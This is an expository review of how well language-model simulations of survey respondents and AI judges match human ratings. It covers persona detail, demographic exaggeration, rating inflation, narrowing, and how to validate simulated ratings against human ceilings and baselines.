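answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific preference + noise

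Suppose people give a chart an average rating of 3.2 and Ana gives it a 5. She tends to rate everything 0.3 points higher than other people, and she particularly likes this kind of chart, which adds 1.0. The remaining 0.5 is noise, perhaps because she was in a good mood. If she rated the chart again next month, only the noise would change.

The last three parts make up her deviation from the item mean. The table shows how much each contributes to the variance of people's deviations, and how much of it the twins and people's own earlier answers could predict.

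| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by twins | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Question-specific preference | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The stable parts account for 61.2% of the variance, so most of what the twins missed was not random. Nearly all of this stable variance was question-specific. People's earlier answers, which the twins never saw, recovered more than half of the question-specific variance, and would have recovered more if they didn't contain noise themselves.

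To get a score that ignores item means, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human mean for each item from both the real and the simulated answers, then squared the correlation between the remainders. This de-meaned R² is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the simulation can explain. Because no simulation can predict the noise in people's answers, the highest possible value for the twins' 49 questions is 61.2%.

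The next table gives the results for four datasets. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and is comparable only within a row, because its definition differs between datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
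| Social science experiments not used in training | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the simulated and human item means correlated at 0.774, so the model could often predict which questions would get higher answers. But it explained only 4.4% of the variation in how people deviated from those means. Ahn and colleagues call this pattern item-mean surrogacy, meaning that the model can approximate the average answer to a question but not an individual's answer.

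The 4.4% is small but real. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study 10,000 times, and the figure never exceeded 0.036%.

A simulation that predicts individuals less accurately than the item mean does can still be useful, because calculating the item mean requires other people's answers to the same question. A team without those answers may learn something from simulated averages, but it shouldn't treat the simulated respondents as particular people. Weak predictions of individuals also limit how much simulated ratings can add to a human sample.

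### What more detail adds

Ahn and colleagues measured the effect of each level of detail in the new studies. Without any information about the person, the de-meaned R² was 0.10%. Demographic facts raised it to 2.19%, and the full survey record raised it to 4.44%. The corresponding correlations were 0.03, 0.15 and 0.21. None of the other released versions, some of which used step-by-step reasoning or newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better than the full survey record.

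The records contain more information than the models extracted. Ahn and colleagues used the same records in a ridge regression, a standard method for predicting from many variables, and it explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations in the new studies and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500. The regression had an important advantage because it was trained on other participants' answers to the question. Still, a team that already has detailed records and some human ratings should probably try a regression before it builds digital twins.

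How much a persona helps depends heavily on the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, the question-specific preferences that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions from other tasks, they accounted for only 0.4%, even though people's preferences were almost as stable on those questions. A description that includes someone's politics offers clues to their views on policy, but may offer none on other subjects. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the information was missing or the model failed to use it.

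This may also be why the simulations of Park and colleagues beat their baseline on the General Social Survey but not in the economic games. The survey personas included the person's other answers to the same survey, many on related subjects. Neither these personas nor the interviews described how people play such games. The newer model may also have helped.

Fine-tuning can bring the spread of simulated answers closer to the human spread without making the answers more accurate. In the new studies, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers increased the typical spread of its answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the question-specific preferences it recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the variance in deviations, and from 5.67% to 0.52% in Twin-2K-500. The added spread mostly didn't match how individual participants differed. The correlation for item means also fell, from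 0.77 to 0.59 in the new studies and from 0.70 to 0.29 in Twin-2K-500.

Yet the fine-tuned model was the most accurate in the tests by Park and colleagues. Its training included the survey questions it later had to answer, which probably explains the difference. The social science experiments fit this explanation. One fine-tuned model had a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the studies in its training data but 0.73% on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, scored 1.50% and 1.77%. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor choice for a team that wants ratings of something new, unless the team can show that the improvement carries over to new material.

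### When demographics matter too much

A model can also treat a personal fact as far more important than it is. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng gave four models the demographic profiles of real people and asked how they would answer questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers was between demographic groups:

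η² = variation between groups / total variation

This is 0 when all groups have the same average answer, and 1 when the groups differ but everybody within a group gives the same answer.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. For a question about the roles of men and women, they explained about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60–69% in the models' answers. The more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

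These differences could mislead a company that wants to advertise to the group that likes its product most. For each question and demographic trait, the researchers compared the highest-scoring group in the simulated answers with the highest-scoring group in the real ones. With Sonnet 4.6, the two groups differed in 50% of cases in the American survey and 72% in the World Values Survey. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was typically 2.3 to 2.5 times as large in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

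In 28% of cases from the World Values Survey, real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points while Sonnet's answers for those groups differed by at least 25. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for them, while simulated people differed by 74. A company that relied on such results might run separate campaigns for customers who want nearly the same thing.

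The share of wrong groups makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because choosing the wrong group matters little when the real groups are almost tied. The small samples may also have exaggerated some of the differences. With about 100 simulated people per question, split into seven political groups, η² would average about 6% even if politics had no effect. That could explain much of the smaller differences in the study, but not 67% or a gap of 74 points.

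The demographic profiles did not make the models good at predicting individuals either. On the American survey, no model was more accurate than a simple lookup table of the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, the table was 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the models. Writing the same profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of the answers, whereas running an identical prompt twice changed 1–3%.

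### Too little and too much at once

Personas can produce too little variation between individuals and too much between groups. Suppose liberals give banks an average rating of 3.1 out of 5 and conservatives 2.9, with individual ratings in both groups ranging from 1 to 5. A model that gives every liberal a 4 and every conservative a 2 makes the gap ten times as large as the real one. It also removes all disagreement within each group, so group membership explains all the variance in the simulated ratings (η² = 1).

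A model that gave every liberal 3.1 and every conservative 2.9 would have an η² of 1. A high value can therefore mean that the groups are too far apart, that the people within them are too similar, or both. Comparing the gaps between groups directly, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng did, helps distinguish these cases.

A persona's effect may also depend on how strongly people associate the trait with the subject. Many people write about politics and banks, so a model can easily learn a stereotype. Far fewer write about how men and women differ in reading an icicle plot, which may be why the 24 user profiles that Shao and colleagues tried barely changed the chart ratings. This explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it directly.

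More detailed personas reduce both errors. Park and colleagues found that simulations with only demographic facts matched a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and the real person only 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73%. The average correlation between real people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the simulations with only demographic facts and 0.38 in those with detailed personas, which still exaggerated the correlation.

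### Earlier answers about related subjects

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, compared demographic facts with answers people had already given for another purpose. The researchers used a large European survey of people aged 50 and over. For participants in France, Germany and Spain, they gave a model either seven demographic facts or those facts plus the person's other answers, about 175 in all. The model then predicted an answer the researchers had withheld.

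They tested 15 questions, five about money and retirement and ten about subjects such as health, work and computer skills. They compared distributions by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the human one. Adding the earlier answers reduced this distance from 0.42 to 0.28 on average and improved the match on 12 of the 15 questions. The average reduction per question was 29%. The largest improvements were for how often people needed help reading medical instructions and how they rated their health. Other health answers probably helped with these, because the researchers withheld only the question being predicted.

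Predictions of individuals improved as well. For people's estimates of their chances of working full-time after 63, the correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.08 when the simulations used demographic facts and 0.28 when they used the earlier answers. A random forest, a conventional machine-learning method, reached 0.44 after training on other people's answers to the question. It predicted individuals better than the detailed simulations on 11 of the 15 questions.

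The same study shows how demographic personas can make simulated people too similar and groups too distinct. The researchers simulated how Americans from the General Social Survey would answer a questionnaire about saving for retirement. On three of the four scales, scores varied less with demographic personas than with detailed ones. On all four, simulated people of the same age group and gender were more alike with demographic personas.

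Garzón and colleagues then checked whether the simulations reproduced an earlier finding about how financial knowledge, willingness to take risks and thinking about the future combine to affect saving. Only the detailed personas produced a significant three-way interaction, meaning the effect of each factor depended on the other two. This success is less convincing because the interaction between willingness to take risks and thinking about the future had the opposite sign from the original study, and another significant interaction was absent from the human data.

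The detailed personas needed no new interviews because the survey answers already existed. However, the survey's privacy rules did not allow the researchers to send people's records to a cloud service, so they had to run a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on their own computers. Companies that hold detailed customer records may face similar restrictions.

A much smaller study used an ordinary rating scale. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang and colleagues asked three models to predict how 19 staff members of after-school programmes would rate 15 statements about exercise, from 1 to 6. Transcripts of 15- to 25-minute interviews about their work and physical activity improved the predictions more than age, race and gender did. If anything, longer interviews led to larger errors, although with 19 people that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest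 that relevance matters more than length. Park and colleagues similarly advise that an interview about fashion would not be worth paying for if the simulation will answer questions about exercise.

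## Ratings that are too high, too low or too close together

Even with a detailed persona, a model may not use a rating scale the way people do. Simulated ratings are often too high and too similar, although some models give lower ratings than people. Even when simulated ratings rank a set of designs in the same order as people's ratings, these errors can lead a team to release the wrong designs or recruit too few people for its next study.

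### Four errors and how to measure them

Rating inflation means that simulated ratings are on average higher than human ratings of the same things. A downward shift means that they are lower. The mean signed error reveals both:

mean signed error = average of (simulated rating − human rating)

The average signed error, which is the model's rating minus the human rating, is positive when the model rates too high and negative when it rates too low. The average absolute error doesn't show the direction, because it is the same for a model that is always half a point too high and one that is always half a point too low.

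Narrowing means that simulated ratings vary less than human ratings of the same things, as GPT-4V's did in Shao and colleagues' scatterplot experiment. The standard deviation of the simulated ratings divided by that of the human ratings measures narrowing. A ratio of 0.5 means the simulated ratings are half as spread out. This ratio is worth calculating both for the designs' average ratings and for individual ratings of the same design, because a model can reproduce the differences between designs while leaving out people's disagreements about each one.

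Midpoint bias is a bunching of ratings around the middle of the scale, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. It shows most clearly in the share of answers at each point of the scale. The mean signed error can mislead, because a model that always answers 3 is too high on products people rate 2 and too low on products they rate 4, and its errors average to zero if there are equal numbers of both. In the product trial by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o usually answered 3 when asked for a rating directly. Its ratings were low for those products, which looks like a downward shift, but they would probably have looked inflated on a set of unpopular products.

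A rank correlation compares only the order of the ratings. It is 1 when the simulated and human orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. A high rank correlation suggests that the simulated ratings can help a team choose a shortlist, but they may still be too high, too low or too close together.

### What the errors do to a decision

Suppose people and simulated respondents rate three designs from 1 to 5, and the team releases any design with an average of 4 or above.

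| Design | People | Simulated respondents | Signed error | Released on human ratings? | Released on simulated ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 4.3 | +1.1 | No | Yes |
| B | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.7 | No | Yes |
| C | 4.4 | 4.7 | +0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The human and simulated ratings put the three designs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, and a team that wanted only the best design would choose correctly. But under the release rule, only one design passes on the human ratings, while all three pass on the simulated ones. The mean signed error is +0.7, and the error is largest for the worst design.

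The gap between the best and worst designs also falls from 1.2 points to 0.4. Subtracting 0.7 from every simulated rating would correct the average but leave that gap unchanged. The smaller gaps also make the order easier to change. If a change in the prompt raised design A's rating by 0.3, A would overtake B in the simulation, but a 0.3 increase in A's human rating would leave it in last place.

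Narrowing can also make a difference look larger than it is. Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual ratings. Suppose this standard deviation is 1.2 for people and 0.2 for simulated respondents. The effects for designs A and B are then:

human effect = (3.8 − 3.2) / 1.2 = 0.5

simulated effect = (4.5 − 4.3) / 0.2 = 1.0

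The difference in points is a third as large in the simulation as in the human ratings, but the standard deviation is a sixth as large, so the standardised effect doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. A team that relied on the simulation to plan a study with people would recruit too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.0 between two groups, a study needs about 17 people in each, but for an effect of 0.5 it needs about 64. With 17 per group, the team would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the real difference.

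### Evidence of inflation

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of simulated and human feedback on a service. The researchers recruited 451 people to play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Each person chatted with an AI customer-service agent and then filled in a survey about it. Language models answered the same questions about the same interactions. The paper calls these models both simulated users and evaluators, so they fall between simulated respondents and AI judges.

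The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as close to people's as those of a typical model in the study. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on whether the agent felt human-like, a question with only three options, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use the agent again, which had five. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a 1-to-5 scale. But it rated the agent's success at the task 0.15 points lower than people did.

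Part of the gap in human-likeness may come from the chat window, which showed people some of the agent's intermediate steps and could make its replies look long-winded. The chat window is less likely to explain the overall scores. Newer models were no better at matching the survey answers. In the paper's main table, Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest, came closest, with an average error of 22% of the scale, compared with 28% for GPT-5.1.

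Simulated customers can also have easier conversations than real ones, so their ratings could be too high even if the model judged each conversation exactly as a person would. When models played the customers, they were more polite and volunteered more information than people did. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one task the agent opened the wrong booking. The human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

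Kuric and colleagues found a similar problem in first-click tests, which record where on a page participants click first to complete a task. Large groups of real participants sometimes clicked on an area the designers hadn't intended. Simulated participants rarely or never chose these areas, so the design looked easier to use than it was.

Several other results come from AI judges rather than simulated respondents. *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, July 2025) compared AI ratings of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the human reviewers' ratings. Three general models and one the researchers had trained wrote advice on each paper, and a small classifier turned the advice into a rating from 1 to 10. The last column gives each standard deviation as a share of the standard deviation of the human ratings.

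| Source of the ratings | Mean | Variance | Spread compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.46 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 0.10 | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.26 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.19 | 36% |
| GUIDE-7B (trained for this task) | 5.81 | 0.22 | 39% |

The models' ratings were 0.7 to 1.3 points too high and varied less than half as much as the reviewers' ratings. Two features of the design probably contributed. The models saw a paper's abstract, claimed contributions, method and experimental setup, but not its results, which reviewers could also criticize. The classifier also produced ratings such as 6.74, which suggests that it averaged several possible scores, and averages vary less than single scores.

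The order of these ratings was still informative. The conference accepted about 32% of all the papers in the test, but it accepted 48% to 51% of the papers that each system rated in its top 30%. As with the three designs, a team would do better to use such ratings to choose the top few than to pass everything above a fixed score.

An AI judge's ratings can also depend on who produced the work. For *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) collected feedback on 90 answers from programming students. OpenAI's o1 wrote 90 of the comments and nine teaching assistants wrote 270. Three researchers, who did not know who had written each comment, gave o1's comments an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the teaching assistants' about 7.9. As a judge, o1 rated its own comments higher than the researchers had and the teaching assistants' comments lower. A single mean signed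 error for all 360 comments would partly hide this, so studies comparing AI-written with human-written text should calculate the error separately for each.

*Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging* (Panda, 2026) is weaker evidence of inflated ratings than it first appears. The prompt didn't mention any flaws or describe a user, so the model, GPT-5.2, was acting as an AI judge rather than a simulated user. It rated ten charts once each on standard questions about visual appeal and readability. All ten had known flaws, such as distracting decoration, manipulated axes or distorted proportions.

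One flawed chart got the maximum of 6 on all five words for visual appeal, and two others got straight 5s and 4s. But three charts got 2s throughout, and the average was about 3.4 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. Readability scores were higher, with six of the ten charts getting a 5 or 6 out of 7 for being easy to understand. Panda collected no human ratings of these charts, so the study can't show whether the scores were too high. People may also like the look of a misleading chart and find it easy to read. A high score for appeal or readability doesn't mean that the model has checked whether the chart is honest, and Panda recommends asking about honesty separately.

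The model also gave all five words the same score for nine of the ten charts. GPT-4V did nearly the same with the textures in Shao and colleagues' study. Asking several similar questions therefore adds less information in a simulation than with people.

### Models that rate too low

Simulated ratings are often too high, but not always. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found two different errors with the same videos and questions. In their study, 673 American adults each watched two short Instagram videos and rated them from 1 to 7 on 17 qualities, such as how exciting, intense or unusual they were. Two models that can process video and sound, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni, predicted each participant's ratings from their profile and the videos they watched.

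Gemini's ratings averaged 2.66, compared with 3.51 for people. They were still too low when the researchers reversed the ends of the scale, so the order of the labels doesn't explain the shift. Qwen's ratings bunched near the midpoint of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43 for people. Their average was about 3.9, slightly higher than people's. Midpoint bias therefore made Qwen's ratings look too high, whereas it made GPT-4o's ratings of popular products look too low.

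Which model did better depends on the measure. Gemini's ratings correlated more strongly with people's than Qwen's did (0.38 compared with 0.24), so it was better at predicting which responses would be relatively high. But its average error on each participant was larger (1.27 points compared with 1.12). A team choosing videos for an advertisement might prefer Gemini, while one reporting average scores without a correction might prefer Qwen.

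AI judges can also differ in whether they rate too high or too low. Liu and colleagues tested another reviewing system, AI Scientist, which reads the whole paper and decides whether to accept it. It accepted 85.4% of the papers with DeepSeek-R1 and 17.1% with GPT-4.1-nano, while the conference itself accepted 31.7%. With GPT-4o-mini it tended to reject everything, although the same model had given the highest ratings when it wrote advice for the classifier. A model that rates high in one setup may therefore rate low in another.

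The same inconsistency appears in surveys. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study in which models' answers to the World Values Survey had low variance and a bias that changed from topic to topic. A correction that works for one topic could therefore make answers on another less accurate.

*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared the average answers of six models with the human averages on the same survey. The two averages differed significantly in 94.4% of 90 comparisons. A significant difference can be small, but the study also drew small random samples of people. The average of two people was closer to the population's average than the model's was in 60.8% of cases. A very small human sample can therefore be more useful for estimating an average than any number of simulated answers.

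### Possible causes

One popular explanation for inflated ratings is that companies train chat models to give replies people like, which may teach them to be positive about everything. Liu and colleagues observed that models not trained for the task mostly gave general praise and rarely criticised a paper. But Gemini is also a chat model, and it rated videos lower than people did. *Probable but Not Valid* also cites evidence that language models do not show the human tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so any agreeableness in the models differs from that tendency.

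The most direct test of whether training models to be agreeable inflates their ratings would compare chat models with base models, which have learned only to continue text. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) makes this comparison, giving both kinds of model the same short scenarios that people rated, with the scale labels in both orders. Base models returned invalid answers much more often, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included base models, so this training remains a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the inflation they found.

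A related explanation is that models give socially desirable answers, ones that make the respondent look good. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) measured this with three models and nine questions from an American election survey. For all three models, simulated respondents gave the desirable answer more often than people did, on average across the questions. This is good evidence for political surveys, but it may not extend to ratings of charts or products, where it is often unclear which answer would make someone look good.

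Models may also rate services too highly because they never experience the effort or annoyance of using them. Having to type the same booking number three times gives a person a reason to score a service low, but a model only reads about it in the transcript. *Avenir-UX* (Tan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 30 user interfaces in which models predicted people's overall judgments moderately well but did worse on ease of use, as would be expected if screenshots don't convey effort.

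Tan and colleagues built an agent that uses a website before rating it. After each step, it rates how easy the step was from 1 to 7. On an American government site for booking camping permits, it gave 6s and 7s while things went well and 1s when the page did not respond to its clicks. Its final usability score was 55 out of 100, a D on a standard grading scale. So an agent that runs into problems can give low ratings. But this was one task on one site, with no human ratings for comparison, and the agent's own difficulty operating the page may have caused some of the problems. A proper test would have people and agents use the same site with and without a fault, and would compare how much the fault lowers each group's ratings.

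Narrowing may have a simpler cause. If a model gives its best guess of each person's rating, the guesses should vary less than the ratings themselves, because nobody can predict all the differences between people. For guesses that correlate with human ratings at r, the squared error is smallest when:

standard deviation of the guesses = r × standard deviation of the human ratings

For Qwen in the video study, this gives 0.24 × 1.43 = 0.34. The standard deviation of Qwen's ratings was 0.82, which was too small to match the spread of people's ratings but more than twice the best value for accurate predictions. A narrower spread than people's is therefore a fault if a team wants a realistic distribution, but not necessarily if it wants accurate individual predictions.

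Some evidence also suggests that asking models to imitate a person makes their answers more alike. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared different models' answers to 1,310 questionnaire items. Variance between models was typically 61% lower when the prompt asked them to answer as a human would than when it was neutral. Perhaps the models have learned a similar picture of a typical person. However, the prompts differed in several ways. The result also concerns differences between models, so it doesn't directly explain why one model gives similar ratings for different personas.

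### Trying to fix the ratings with a better prompt

Shrestha and colleagues tried two common improvements. One added three example videos to the prompt, each with the profile and ratings of one real participant. The other had the model describe the video, explain how the person would react and how that reaction translated into ratings, and then give the ratings. In the table of results, agreement is 1 for a perfect match and falls if the ratings are in the wrong order or shifted up or down. Agreement between two people with similar profiles was 0.29.

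| Prompt | Gemini: agreement | Gemini: average error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and video only | 0.14 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 1.12 |
| With three examples | 0.23 | 1.17 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| With written reasoning | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 1.31 |

The examples helped a little. Both the examples and the written reasoning reduced the bunching near the midpoint, but the reasoning lowered both models' ratings further and increased their errors. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that people judge a video's excitement quickly, while writing out reasoning makes the model's judgment more analytical. None of the six versions was clearly better than predicting the average human rating for everyone, which would have been off by about 1.1 points if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped.

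In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges received six examples and information about each user, such as their papers, then predicted whether the user would like parts of a personalised research tool's output. Even with this help, they did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Moving such ratings up or down wouldn't help, because they contain almost no information about what the users like.

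Telling an AI judge to be strict can reduce rating inflation. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge whether suggested website improvements were useful. It approved 43% of the suggestions that human experts had considered useless. After the researchers added one sentence encouraging conservative judgments, agreement with the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts had judged only 43 suggestions, so the improvement may amount to two or three changed verdicts. A newer model, GPT-5.5, raised agreement further, to 0.59. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.72, measured after they had discussed their disagreements.

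Strictness can also lower the wrong ratings. Liu and colleagues gave models detailed criteria for judging papers. Criteria about novelty lowered one paper's rating from 5.8 to 4.9, closer to the reviewers' score of 3.5. Criteria about soundness lowered another's from 6.3 to 5.2, although reviewers had given it 7.5. Across the test papers, asking only about soundness made all three models slightly worse at identifying which papers would be accepted. A team that adds "be strict" to a prompt should therefore check the order of the ratings as well as their average.

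Instructions to behave more like a real customer had mixed effects in a small test by Zhou and colleagues. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But emotional language became rarer, and expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate. The overall score for resemblance to real users fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

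Training on human ratings has worked better than prompting, at least for questions like those in the training data. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how particular people would rate the look of websites from 1 to 9. Its average error was 0.88 points, compared with 1.22 for GPT-5.5 without this training, and its correlation with people's ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.43. Most of the gain came from the training, since the error was already 0.96 before the researchers refined the prompt. All four researchers work at Woven by Toyota, which develops such tools. They compared the model with a baseline that always guesses the most common rating, but not with one that guesses each website's average human rating, which is harder to beat.

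More general training did not have the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people. These models' survey answers were further from real customers' answers than those of most general models. Even training on the right task may only partly correct the problem. Liu and colleagues first taught GUIDE-7B to imitate DeepSeek-R1's advice, then trained it further on human reviews. Its ratings were 0.68 points too high on average, compared with 0.91 for DeepSeek-R1, but still less than half as spread out as the reviewers' ratings.

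## Checking simulated ratings against people

A team can tell whether simulated ratings are too high or too close together only by comparing them with human ratings of the same things. It also needs reference points to interpret the result, because a model that agrees with people 85% of the time may be nearly as good as a second group of people or no better than a simple rule.

### How to run the check

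A team should start by writing down the decision that depends on the ratings and the kind of agreement it needs between simulated and human ratings. Suppose a company has redesigned 300 charts and will adopt each new version only if people find it easier to read than the old one. The company needs both sets of ratings to lead to the same conclusions, so it defines the possible conclusions in advance. Either the new version's average rating is at least 0.3 points higher, or the old version's is, or there is no clear difference.

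Next, people rate both versions of 80 randomly chosen charts, with the same instructions and scale that the model will get. The company uses 20 of these charts to write and adjust its prompts, and holds out the other 60 for the test, because the prompts might work only on the charts used to adjust them. It holds out charts because it wants to predict ratings of other charts. To predict how new customers would rate the same charts, it should hold out people instead.

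The human ratings provide a ceiling, which is the best result anyone could reasonably expect from a simulation. The company randomly splits the people who rated each chart into two halves and counts how often the halves support the same conclusion. Suppose they do so for 54 of the 60 charts, or 90%. Each half has fewer people than the full sample, so its averages are less precise and this ceiling is slightly too low. For correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula corrects the problem:

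reliability of the full sample = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the two halves' averages. If r is 0.60, the reliability of the full sample is 0.75. Even a perfect prediction of the true averages would then correlate with the sample's averages at only √0.75 = 0.87.

The same human ratings show how well a simple rule would do. If people preferred the new version of 42 of the 60 charts, a rule that always picks the new version is right 70% of the time, and the model has to beat that baseline. The table gives a suggested ceiling and baseline for each kind of agreement.

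| Agreement needed | Human ceiling | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Item means | Correlation and average gap between two halves of the raters | The average rating of all objects, or a regression on simple facts such as price |
| Distribution | Distance between the two halves' distributions | The average distribution for other objects |
| Individual answers | The same people's answers a few weeks later | The item mean among other people |
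| Conclusions | How often the two halves support the same conclusion | The most common conclusion, or an expert's prediction |

The company can calculate the ceiling and the baseline without any simulated ratings, so it can set its pass mark before it runs the model on the held-out charts. It might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy to lie above 70%. If the model is right about 51 of the 60 charts, its accuracy is 85%, with an interval from about 74% to 92%, and it passes. If there were only 20 charts and the model was right about 17, its accuracy would also be 85%, but the interval would run from about 64% to 95% and it would fail. Recruiting more raters for the same 20 charts would do little to narrow that interval, so a check needs enough objects as well as enough people.

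When checking average simulated ratings, it is better to set the largest error acceptable for the decision, such as 0.2 points, and require the confidence interval for the error to stay within that limit. Requiring only "no significant difference from people" is a poor standard, because a small study may miss even a large error.

### An audit of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, followed most of these steps. Their human data came from Šarkauskaitė's spring 2020 survey of 263 employees in Lithuania, who answered 68 items about attitudes to change at work, engagement and their own performance. They gave 37 language models profiles of 100 of these employees, with facts such as age, role and sector, and had each model answer the whole questionnaire in Lithuanian as each employee. They fixed their analysis plan before running any model.

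They scored each model by combining five comparisons with people, each with a maximum of 1:

score = 0.25 × distributions + 0.25 × correlations + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × indirect effect + 0.10 × group differences

Distributions show how often each answer occurs, and correlations measure how answers to different items rise and fall together. Consistency measures how well the items about attitudes to change fit together as one scale. The indirect effect is the link between attitudes to change and self-rated performance through engagement. Employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Group differences include those between managers and other staff.

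| Source of the answers | Distributions | Correlations | Consistency | Indirect effect | Group differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Real answers from 53 held-out people | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Statistical baseline | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
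| Average of all the models' answers | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The baseline is a Gaussian copula, a program that learns how often people choose each answer and how their answers to different items are related, then generates invented respondents with the same patterns. It has no information about what the questions mean, but it scored about the same as the best language model and higher than the other 36.

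The comparison somewhat favors the baseline. The researchers fitted it on the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate, and those employees were also among the 263 whose answers served as the standard. The models had no access to anyone's answers. The result shows that a simulation can get a high score without any understanding of the questions. Language models could still be useful to a team without human data, because such a team couldn't use this baseline.

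The best model also came close to the 53 held-out people, but its overall score does not reflect large differences from real respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the simulated one 99% of the time for the median model and at least 97% for every model. It could not distinguish the copula's respondents from people.

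MiniMax M3 came first largely because it matched the indirect effect almost exactly, which may partly be luck. The effect was 0.16 among all 263 employees. The sample of 100 real people scored 0.71 on this part, which means their effect was off by about 0.15, nearly the size of the full effect. A sample of 100 is therefore too small for a reliable comparison. Still, five models were much further off and scored zero, because their indirect effects were four to seven times as large as people's.

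The simulated answers also varied too little. The standard deviation of each respondent's answers across the items averaged 1.19 points for people and 0.79 for the models. The models chose the ends of the scale less often and the midpoint more often, even though the prompt told them to use the full scale. Giving them examples of real people's answers didn't close the gap either.

To check for false findings, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven other chains of relationships in which people showed no significant indirect effect. The models' pooled answers showed a significant indirect effect in four of them. Pooling produces a very large sample, in which even tiny effects become significant, so single models give a fairer test, and the median model produced two false effects. Someone searching simulated answers for new relationships would therefore probably find some that don't exist in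 people.

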